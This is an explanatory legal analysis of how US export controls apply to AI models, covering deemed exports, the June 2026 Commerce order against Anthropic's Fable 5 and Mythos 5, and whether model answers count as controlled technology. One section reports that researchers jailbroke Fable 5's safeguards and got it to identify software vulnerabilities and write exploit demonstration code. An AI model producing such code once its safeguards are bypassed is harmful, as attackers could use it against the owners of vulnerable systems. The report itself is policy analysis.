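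The current definitions come from BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a "protected individual", a category that includes refugees. Someone on a student or work visa is a foreign person, no matter how long they have lived in the country. A company is foreign unless it is incorporated in the United States or organised to do business there. A foreign embassy in Washington is a foreign person, but a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary is not, although its employees on visas are.

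The law treats the export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A researcher born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Germany counts as German. If the country is unclear, an employer can ask BIS, which looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its guidance page *Deemed exports*. Companies complained in 2015 that they could not easily tell who was a permanent resident of a foreign country. BIS thought the complaint had merit but did not change the rule.

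### What counts as a release

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release occurs when a foreign person learns technology or source code by inspecting an item, or when someone shares it with them in speech or writing.

When BIS adopted this wording, it explained that an inspection is a release only if it actually reveals something. A visitor who glances at a machine on a factory tour does not necessarily learn how to build it. BIS also said that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because it reveals nothing. That statement appears only in BIS's explanation, but the word "reveals" in the regulation supports the same reading. Some commenters wanted BIS to add "actually" to the regulation, but BIS thought its intent was already clear.

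Passwords need separate treatment because they let people reach information that nobody has yet shown them. If someone uses a password to obtain controlled technology, BIS holds that person responsible for the release, not the company that stored the file. BIS took this position with hackers in mind, but the rule against knowingly handing over an encryption key also covers passwords, so a company cannot avoid a licence requirement by giving someone a password.

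The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code. Programmers write readable source code, which another program usually translates into object code, the instructions that a computer runs. Section 734.13 covers source code "but not object code". An American company can therefore give a foreign employee in Ohio a working copy of a controlled program without exporting it, as long as she gets only the object code and learns no technology from it. Emailing the same copy to her in Nairobi would be an export.

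### Four people in the United States

A French researcher at an American laboratory opens a model's weight files to study how the model works. This is a strong case for a deemed export. Weights are probably technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to them is probably a release. The laboratory's best reply is that weights resemble object code because they are numbers that a computer uses and a person cannot read. But the EAR exclude object code by name, and they don't do the same for weights. Under BIS's 2016 explanation, no release has happened if the researcher has permission to open the files but never does.

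An Indian engineer at the same laboratory reads the code that trains the model. The rule covers her case even more clearly, because it names source code. The code also shows her how to build a model, and that kind of knowledge is what people normally mean by technology. The laboratory's main way to avoid the rule is to show that the code is already public, as many software libraries used in training are.

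A foreign user or employee inside the country does not necessarily need a licence. Most weights are unlisted, and training code probably is too, so a laboratory can ordinarily show both to foreign staff. That changes if BIS sends the laboratory an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

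A Brazilian accountant who uses the laboratory's model to draft reports sees only her prompts and the answers. Working for the company that owns the weights does not make this a release of the model. The answer may differ for employees who test unreleased models, which often have fewer safeguards than the public versions. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article on the national-security law site Just Security, warns that testing a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons could release controlled information to the tester. Any such release would come from a particular answer rather than from access to the model.

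The Kenyan student in Ohio has the weakest connection to the technology. She pays for a subscription and gets the same service as her American classmates. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat her use as a release, because she sees only the answers. The government's case against her is weaker in one respect than when she lived in Nairobi, because the answers no longer leave the country.

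The government could argue that a subscriber can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training her own model on its answers. The essay replies that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet giving a foreigner object code in the United States is not an export. The comparison is imperfect because BIS wrote an exclusion for object code but not for a model's answers. Still, a foreign employee with a compiled program has the entire working product, while a subscriber has much less. Distillation also gives her only a new model that imitates the original, without revealing the original weights.

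### Two enforcement cases

In 2007, Intevac, a company in Santa Clara, California, gave a Russian engineer on its staff a login to a server that held controlled drawings and blueprints for a product used to make hard disk drives. In its *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc* (2014), BIS charged the company with releasing the technology to Russia. After discovering the problem, Intevac applied for a licence on 5 June 2007, but the engineer kept his access while the application was pending. BIS added three charges for that period, which it treated as more serious because the company knew what was happening.

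BIS granted the licence on 20 September, so four of the five charges concerned information it was willing to let the engineer have. Intevac reported the violations itself and paid $115,000 without admitting or denying the charges. The licence took three and a half months, which would be a long time to keep an AI researcher away from a new model.

The law firm Wiggin and Dana noted that the settlement did not explicitly say the engineer had opened the files. Export Law Blog accused BIS of disregarding its own definitions by treating a password as a release. BIS's 2016 explanation supports the critics, since a login gives only potential access until someone uses it. The separate rule on passwords could still apply to a company that knows its employee will open the files and lets him do so without a licence.

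The fifth charge concerned an employee of Intevac's Chinese subsidiary, who logged in to the California server from Shenzhen and opened a file of controlled drawings. BIS treated this as an ordinary export because the drawings themselves reached China, whereas someone who uses a hosted model from Shenzhen receives only its answers.

The other case led to the criminal conviction of John Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee who worked on a US Air Force project to control the flight of small military drones. The project team first kept a Chinese graduate student at the university away from the controlled data, which an American student handled at a partner company. The Chinese student later gained access to weekly technical reports, and an Iranian student had access to the test equipment. The university's export-control officer told Roth that the data was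 controlled and that he must not take it abroad, but he took project documents to China.

A jury convicted Roth on 17 counts, including 15 of exporting military items without a licence. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Roth* (2011), holding that prosecutors had to prove only that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the items were on the government's list of military goods. A laboratory manager who ignored a similar warning from a compliance officer would risk prosecution, because ECRA also punishes wilful violations.

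*Roth* does not settle what "release" means in the EAR because prosecutors brought the case under the separate rules for military items, which also restrict services to foreigners. Both cases concerned unpublished technical information or equipment from a development project, and neither involved a customer using a finished commercial product.

### Why providers cannot easily check citizenship

A provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). An IP address gives a rough location, which helps a provider block users in a particular country, but it doesn't show their citizenship. The Kenyan student and an American roommate may share an IP address and have cards from the same bank.

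To exclude foreign persons reliably, a provider would have to ask everyone, including Americans, for a passport, residency card or similar proof. Intevac had to check one employee, whose nationality it could easily establish. Anthropic had no reliable way to check all its users in June 2026, so it cut off everyone.

When a business buys access to a model, one API key may serve thousands of employees whom the provider never deals with. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that foreign staff may also reach a model indirectly, through a coding tool or sales platform that can send their requests to it automatically. The firm advised companies to work out which foreign employees could use the models in this way. An employer is better placed than the provider to find out, but American law limits what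 the employer may do with the information.

### Checking employees without discriminating

Immigration law generally forbids American employers to hire, fire or recruit on the basis of citizenship, immigration status or national origin. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), investigators found employers who broke this law because they misunderstood export controls. The EAR restrict what a foreign person may see, but the department explains that they contain no hiring rules and do not require companies to reserve jobs for citizens.

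Export law and anti-discrimination law conflict less than employers sometimes assume. The EAR take the term "protected individual" from the same immigration provision that bans citizenship discrimination. Export law therefore gives a laboratory no reason to reject a refugee, and it treats permanent residents like citizens. According to the National Law Review, General Motors' settlement with the government over its checks on permanent residents required the company to stop demanding their foreign passports as a condition of employment. It also had to separate its export checks from its checks on permission to work.

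Visa holders are the people whose access a laboratory may have to limit. According to a guide on the legal site Mondaq, an employer sponsoring a worker for certain visas, such as the H-1B for skilled workers, must certify on the petition whether an export licence is required. A laboratory might truthfully certify in May that it needed no licence, then receive an is-informed letter in June imposing a licence requirement.

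### Vetting staff according to risk

American laboratories could lose much of their talent if foreigners were barred from the most sensitive work. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The deemed-export rule affects a smaller share, since the estimate includes citizens and permanent residents. The article also reports that before June 2026 officials considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

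The article recommends that AI laboratories adopt technology control plans, which defence contractors and chip makers already use. These are written rules on who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The laboratory would check most employees only for immigration status and against government lists. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also answer questions about their contacts with certain countries. The few who could copy the weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. Because a model can produce controlled information on request, the laboratory would also record employees' prompts and the model's answers.

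California law complicates the deeper checks because an employer that commissions certain background reports must tell the employee what the inquiry covers and let her request a copy, which could expose counterintelligence information. The article suggests that the federal government could run the sensitive checks and give the laboratory only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already includes help with vetting staff in the support the government may offer AI companies.

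Vetting does not replace a licence when the law requires one. Licence exceptions let nationals of some partner countries see certain controlled technology, but according to Just Security, no similar exception covers Chinese nationals. A laboratory would have to apply separately for each Chinese researcher and keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. The government's policy is to refuse such applications for military technical data, so according to the article, laboratories will probably exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests.

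But vetting can cover people whom the deemed-export rule misses. A US citizen who plans to sell a model's weights to a foreign government can open the files at work without triggering the rule, and only the later transfer would be an export.

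## What legal authority did the June 2026 order against Anthropic rest on?

Commerce cited two provisions in its order of 12 June 2026. The first, in the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second, in ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technology. The first is a doubtful basis for a requirement that covered every foreigner in the world, and Commerce does not appear to have followed the procedure that goes with the second. It withdrew the order after 18 days.

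### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

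A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government powerful models before releasing them. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials had tested Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that they had approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

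Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the evening of Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered Anthropic's own employees on visas. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Spencer Fane says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

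The two sides began talks almost immediately, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick sent a second letter that relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 only. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide that model to approved organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

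Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The EAR do not treat an American organisation as a foreign person, so the first letter had never barred Anthropic from serving these organisations' American staff. The second letter helped mainly by removing the need to sort their employees by nationality. It also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the version with fewer safeguards, though they still needed a licence for the public one.

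Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, dated 30 June. "A license is no longer required," he wrote in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. No part of the original licence requirement remained, although some reports call this a partial reversal. Fable 5 became available to users again on 1 July.

The withdrawal was conditional on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke those commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice or a hearing. BIS normally attaches conditions to a licence, but there was no licence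 here, so the main way to enforce these conditions is the threat of another letter.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Using it, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

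The government's account comes largely from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. As Rozenshtein relates it, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort. According to Axios, the administration thought Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously.

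Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. When it ran the same tests on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

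These comparisons are good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about the next one. Officials may have cared less about a few old bugs than about the filters failing, because Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without them. But any filtered model could fail in the same way, and Anthropic warned that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no leading developer could release anything.

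Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves why Commerce acted, but it made the lack of a public explanation harder to defend.

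Lutnick's stated ground was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, so the legal case did not depend on the jailbreak. He did not explain what those users might do with the models.

### How an is-informed letter works

Most end-use controls depend on what the exporter knows. A company that has no reason to suspect its customer of building missiles can usually sell that customer an unlisted machine without a licence. But BIS can send the company an is-informed letter to warn it that certain exports carry too much risk. The company then needs a licence for those exports, even if it disagrees.

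Many of the end-use controls in part 744 of the EAR, including those on chemical weapons, missiles and military users, let BIS tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. ECRA also provides for such individual notices. BIS does not have to publish a letter or ask for comments first, and a letter binds only the company that receives it.

Until June 2026, BIS was best known for using these letters on chips. In August 2022 it told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their most advanced AI processors to China, and about six weeks later it published a rule that applied to everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that letters about chips and chipmaking equipment have often come before public restrictions. The law firm HSF Kramer says BIS has been using the letters more often, and cites a 2025 letter to Nvidia about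 products for China.

The chip letters covered hardware leaving the United States, mostly for one country, while the Anthropic letter applied to every country and to foreigners already in the United States. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's ordinary online portal, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, but the portal handles individual applications and could hardly have cleared every foreign user of Fable 5.

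Lawyers also disagree about what the letter prohibited. Lutnick restricted the export, reexport and transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models", using the definitions in the EAR. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. His criticism has merit if remote use is not an export, which is the better reading of the regulations. On that reading, Anthropic could have kept serving ordinary customers abroad and blocked only foreign employees who handled the weights or source code.

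Commerce evidently read its letter more broadly. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) quotes a 26 June letter in which Lutnick wrote that he would "permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5. He would hardly have needed to permit access if he thought the first letter did not restrict it. Anthropic's caution also made sense, since it had 90 minutes to decide and its executives could face prosecution if they guessed wrong.

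### The military-intelligence ground

Section 744.22 of the EAR requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it is meant for a military-intelligence user in one of about a dozen countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. Paragraph (b), which Lutnick cited, lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach such a user.

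The regulation defines these users as the intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. China's Ministry of State Security probably falls outside the definition because it is a civilian agency, although Western governments have accused it of major hacking campaigns. Criminal gangs that hack hospitals for ransom are also outside it. Much of the danger from a model that can hack therefore comes from people section 744.22 does not cover.

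The models themselves are probably items subject to the EAR, since the weights are in the United States and unpublished. The EAR excludes published software, meaning software that the public can obtain and pass on. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could invoke this exclusion because so many people had access to Fable 5, but Anthropic's users never received a copy of the model.

The government's best argument for a worldwide order is that the regulation also covers "diversion", which means an item reaching someone other than its declared recipient. Section 744.22 limits where the dangerous user is, but it doesn't limit where the exporter first sends the item. If a trading company in Dubai might be buying chips for the Chinese army, BIS can reasonably require a licence for sales to Dubai. Nvidia disclosed in August 2023 that it needed licences for some customers outside China, including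 some in the Middle East. Diverting access to a hosted model is easier still, because a GRU officer needs only an account registered in another country and a connection that hides his location.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export attorney, finds the government's case persuasive. It argues that a capable AI model is exactly the kind of dual-use technology that export controls exist for, and that it is prudent to stop the exports first and debate the technical details later. That is a good reason for BIS to have a fast procedure, but it doesn't explain why the order had to cover so many people.

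The risk of diversion might justify a licence for countries with many known front companies, or for customers who hide their identity. Neither concern applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, because the company knew who they were and could have monitored how they used the model. Paragraph (b) also refers to "specific exports", but the order specified only the product and covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using that finding to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

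The licence policy in section 744.22 also fits the June order badly. BIS generally presumes that it should deny applications under that section. That makes sense for a sale to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, but under the June order the same presumption would have applied to a translator in Jakarta.

### The emerging-technology ground

Section 4817 of ECRA, which Congress passed in 2018, deals with new technologies that matter for national security but are not yet on a control list. It has no list of countries and does not mention military intelligence, so it can support a worldwide licence requirement more easily than section 744.22. Reuters quoted an export control expert who said Commerce had never before used the power that Lutnick cited.

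Section 4817 also expressly allows Commerce to act by letter. Subsection (b)(1) requires it to control the technologies concerned, including through interim controls such as "informing a person that a license is required for export". But those controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out how the government must identify it.

Commerce must do so with the Defense, Energy and State Departments, in a regular interagency process that includes a public comment period. The agencies must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether the controls would work. Anthropic's claim that Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities is directly relevant to whether they would work. The government has not announced that it put Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through any such process.

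Commerce could respond that interim controls are meant for emergencies, because a public comment period takes weeks and a dangerous technology may already be abroad by then. But under the statute's text, their purpose is to let BIS control a technology by letter after the agencies have identified it and before BIS has written a regulation for it. A court that read the statute literally would ask when the government had identified these models, or at least the technology behind them.

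In November 2018, BIS asked the public which emerging technologies it should control and listed artificial intelligence and machine learning among 14 categories. Commerce might point to that notice, but BIS was still seeking help in identifying the technologies, and the category was broad enough to include software that sorts photographs.

Section 4817 also makes it harder to justify treating all countries alike, as the June order did by applying the same restrictions to Canada as to North Korea. When it sets the level of control, Commerce must consider which countries the United States already restricts exports to, and the technology's likely uses and users. It must at least require a licence for countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo, though it can go further.

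Anthropic could also point to section 4817's exception for ordinary commercial products. Commerce does not have to require a licence when an American company sells or licenses a finished item, with its associated technology, that it generally makes available to its customers. Fable 5 fits that description well, but Mythos 5 does not, because Anthropic chose who could use it. The exception would not have protected Fable 5 outright, since Commerce could still choose to require a licence. However, it suggests that Congress was more worried about companies sharing know-how than about sales of finished products.

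Commerce also may not use section 4817 to control technology covered by the exemptions in IEEPA, the sanctions statute, including the exemption for informational materials. If a model or its answers count as informational materials, the second ground fails, whatever process Commerce followed. ECRA has no general exemption of this kind, and the first ground has no equivalent limit.

Both grounds require a "technology" or another item that Commerce can control. To count as technology, the models must be necessary for the development, production or use of some product, and Mayer Brown observes that the letter did not identify one. Earlier controls covered weights, and the firm thinks this would be the first time Commerce had treated a whole model as the controlled item.

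Section 744.22 lets BIS send a letter without the interagency process, but only because of a risk tied to the named countries. Section 4817 applies worldwide, but only to technology that the agencies have identified. The June order needed to skip the interagency process and apply worldwide, but citing both provisions doesn't allow Commerce to combine these powers without their limits.

### Questions from Congress

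On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Congressman Liccardo, 2026). They asked him to confirm which provisions he had used and what facts showed a risk of military-intelligence use. They also asked who had tested the models, whether rival models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and who could restore access and by what criteria.

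Their second question, which addressed the weakest part of the legal case, was whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817 and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. The question is a good one even though the letter cites subsection (b)(2)(B), which covers the level of control, instead of subsection (a), which contains the process.

The members wanted an answer by 26 June, the day Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic. Commerce does not appear to have answered them publicly. In a 3 August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators were still asking which legal authorities the administration meant to use. They asked whether it would use export controls against foreigners inside the United States, and how an affected company could contest a decision.

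Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments on licence applications, but "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" for is-informed letters.

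Kessler's testimony is a reasonable defence of a letter under section 744.22, which does not require BIS to consult anyone. It does not answer the members' question about section 4817, and it makes an order under that section harder to defend. Section 4817 requires the agencies to identify the technology together before Commerce restricts it, which is a separate step from reviewing a licence application.

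Kessler also denied that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. He said the decision rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks" of letting the model spread. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. By Anthropic's account, CAISI found even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still leave an unacceptable risk if the model behind them is dangerous enough, but Commerce has not published an assessment that makes this case.

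### Would restricting Americans' support have worked better?

Lawyers have suggested other powers, though each would have produced a different order. The unenforced entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, would not have helped much, because it did not cover use through an API. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, mentions military export rules and sanctions law as possible alternatives. Within the EAR, the best candidate for regulating a hosted service is section 744.6, which can apply even when nothing is exported.

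Under that section, "U.S. persons", including American companies, need a licence to "support" nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work in specified circumstances. They also need one to support a military-intelligence user in the countries that section 744.22 names. Support includes performing any contract or service that the person knows may assist these users. An American company that knowingly gave a GRU unit an account on a hosted model would be providing such a service, wherever the weights were.

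BIS can also send is-informed letters under this section. It could have told Anthropic that it needed a licence to serve customers in certain countries, or accounts with particular warning signs, because serving them might support military intelligence. Commerce would not have had to prove that a prompt and its answer were an export.

But section 744.6 has the same limited list of users as section 744.22. It gives BIS no general power over a Brazilian bank or a Kenyan student, and it would not cover a criminal gang with no link to weapons or military intelligence. It would also add little against customers who are openly in China and Russia, since Anthropic does not offer its service there. A rule that depends on what the provider knows or can detect would often miss spies who use false identities.

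### A temporary listing

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that BIS has not yet classified elsewhere. BIS can add an item because it offers a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign-policy reasons, if the Defense and State Departments agree. The Y is a placeholder for the type of item, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521. Exporting a listed item normally requires a licence for every destination except Canada. A listing lasts a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

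BIS has already used this category for AI. In January 2020 it listed certain software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. The entry described features of the software, such as a graphical interface for marking objects in the images, and applied to any company whose product had them.

Unlike the June order, a similar entry for models with advanced hacking abilities would have given developers criteria to read and held Anthropic's competitors to the same rule. The agreement of two other departments would also have made the decision look less like a quarrel with one company. BIS can publish such an entry quickly, without asking for comments first.

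Criteria based on hacking ability would be difficult to write because that ability is a matter of degree and changes with each release, whereas a satellite-image program has recognisable features. A listing would cover weights and unpublished code that a developer sent abroad or showed to foreign staff. It would not make remote use an export, because it would only determine which items need a licence. BIS would still have to show that a foreign customer using the model remotely had received a listed item.

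### Military rules on defence services

The broadest alternative is the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules on military exports, which control "defense services" as well as weapons. A defense service includes helping a foreign person design, make, repair or use a "defense article", an item on the US Munitions List. The rules apply whether the foreign person is in the United States or abroad, even if no product crosses a border.

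If a hosted model helped a foreign engineer redesign a missile's guidance system, the State Department could argue that the provider had supplied a defence service without a licence. The provider would reply that an automatic answer from a general-purpose product does not count as the company "furnishing" assistance, especially if nobody there knew about the conversation. The rule could cover only answers that helped with defence articles. Help finding a flaw in an ordinary web server would usually fall outside it, because commercial software is not on the Munitions List.

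The State Department could go further and put the model itself on the US Munitions List, which has a miscellaneous category, much like 0Y521, for articles that do not yet fit elsewhere. Helping foreigners use the model would then be a defence service, and running it for them over the internet would very likely count as one. Of all these powers, this one would come closest to supporting a ban on foreign access without relying on the EAR's definition of an export.

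Listing a consumer product under military export rules would also be an extreme step. The State Department's policy is to add items that give a "critical military or intelligence advantage". Mythos 5, with its small group of approved users, might meet that test. The case for Fable 5 would be weaker, because its safeguards were supposed to withhold the abilities that made Mythos 5 valuable. Listing either model would apply the rules to its developer's routine work with foreign staff, and foreign customers would need the State Department's approval even for everyday uses such as help with a spreadsheet.

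## Can a model's answers be controlled as technology?

Some of a model's answers can be controlled as technology. If a hosted model gives a user abroad unpublished information needed to build a machine on the control list, the answer is probably an export of technology, even though the model stays on a server in Virginia. Few answers fit that description, so this argument is a good basis for blocking certain kinds of answer but a weak one for cutting off a whole model.

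Rozenshtein suggested in his article on the June order that a model's answers could be controlled as technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use an item, and the items they cover include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that would let a foreign adversary carry out such an attack is therefore arguably technology. This argument helps the government avoid the dispute over whether a subscriber receives the model. She never sees the weights, but she reads the answer, and Harvard Law Review accepts that the provider has released it to her. The same is true of the Kenyan student in Ohio, so giving the student an answer that contains controlled technology could be a deemed export.

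### The test for controlled technology

BIS's *Part 772*, which defines terms in the EAR, lists the forms technology can take. These include written and spoken communications, formulae and tables, so a chat reply can qualify just as a blueprint can. The definition doesn't require a human author. But the information has to be necessary, so an answer that is merely helpful may not qualify.

Most technology in this broad sense can leave the country without a licence. The General Technology Note, in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774*, limits the control list to technology that is "required" for a listed item. BIS defines "required" technology as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance level, characteristic or function that puts the item on the list.

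BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer using techniques A, B and C can reach only 399, but it can reach 400 if it adds D and E. Only D and E are "required" technology, so A, B and C are free to export even though the manufacturer needs all five to make the controlled product.

Some entries have no numerical threshold. The entry for certain military aircraft, for example, depends on whether the aircraft is specially designed for military use, so any technology peculiar to making an aircraft military counts, however minor.

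BIS proposed a definition of "peculiarly responsible" in 2015 but left it out of the 2016 final rule. The best guidance is a note on a related phrase, "specially designed". The note explains why a garage door opener does not count as a device specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically, which the control list covers. The opener also sends a coded signal, but its short range and simple coding mean it lacks the properties that make such devices suitable for the job. BIS looks for a "direct and proximate causal relationship" between the property and the controlled function. By analogy, a model's explanation of how radio signals work would not be controlled just because someone building a controlled device would need to understand it.

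"Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS has long read the list as requiring all six unless an entry names only some of them, so instructions that cover only the operation of a listed machine often fall outside the control on "use" technology.

### A textbook and a machine

The EAR do not cover the information in a published metallurgy textbook because it is already public, and this remains true when a model summarises a chapter for a student in Cairo. The EAR also exclude what a teacher covers in a catalogue course open to the public.

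It is less clear whether an answer can be controlled when the model combines published facts to reach an unpublished conclusion. A model might read 50 published papers and work out a technique that appears in none of them. The EAR have no general exception for unpublished information that a clever reader could have deduced from published sources. As models get better at original research, developers will be less able to assume that an answer is public because the training data was public.

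Suppose an engineer in Malaysia is building a machine tool that is controlled if its precision exceeds a stated limit, and she asks which settings to use to calibrate it during assembly. If the settings are unpublished and raise the machine's precision from just below the limit to just above it, they resemble techniques D and E and are probably controlled production technology. Advice on keeping the workshop at a steady temperature is probably not controlled, because it would help with almost any machine. If she already owned the machine and asked how to run it, she would be asking only about operation, but the answer could still be controlled if she needed it to make another listed product.

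Whether the provider needs a licence to send the calibration settings also depends on the control-list entry and the country. The settings might be wrong, since models sometimes invent plausible figures, and settings that do not work are not necessary for making anything. To classify the answer correctly, the provider would have to know whether the settings were correct, which might mean testing them on a machine.

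### Hacking tools and the people who fix them

The June dispute was about hacking, and the control list has entries written for hacking. They centre on "intrusion software", which avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to take or change data or run outside instructions. An exploit, code that takes advantage of a weakness in a program, often fits this definition. But BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain that the entries cover the tools that launch and control intrusion software and the know-how for writing it, not the exploits themselves.

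| What the model returns | Position on the control list |
|---|---|
| A report that a program contains a weakness | Not listed |
| Exploit code for that weakness | Not listed, even if it is intrusion software |
| An unpublished explanation of how to develop intrusion software | 4E001.c, unless the disclosure exclusion applies |
| A program specially designed to deliver or control intrusion software | 4D004 |

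By BIS's own account, the control list covered neither the vulnerability reports nor the exploit code that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. The list might have covered an explanation accompanying the code, and the State Department's rules cover some military exploits. But the jailbreak, as Anthropic described it, is a poor example of a model exporting listed technology.

Even technology on the control list can be exempt when people exchange it to deal with a security problem. The exemption comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on which exports to control. After companies criticised an early American proposal, the United States reopened negotiations in 2016 and 2017, according to BIS's later rule on govinfo. The revised entry excludes technology exchanged to respond to a cyber incident or for "vulnerability disclosure", which means finding, reporting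 or analysing a weakness with the people responsible for fixing it, in order to fix it.

The same answer can therefore be controlled or not depending on who asked. If the network administrator of a Polish hospital asks how an attacker could exploit a flaw in the hospital's own systems, the explanation probably qualifies for the exclusion, but it does not if a stranger asks the same question out of curiosity. A provider sees an account and a prompt, and either person could claim to be the administrator.

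Someone who does not qualify may still be able to receive the explanation without a licence under an exception called ACE, which covers private users in most countries. In a group of countries that includes China and Russia, ACE excludes most government users and covers private users only for disclosure and incident response, except for a few favoured groups such as banks and hospitals. It is also unavailable when the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to tamper with a system without its owner's permission. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) points out that the exclusion for know-how has no such limit on government recipients, because it takes the technology out of the entry altogether.

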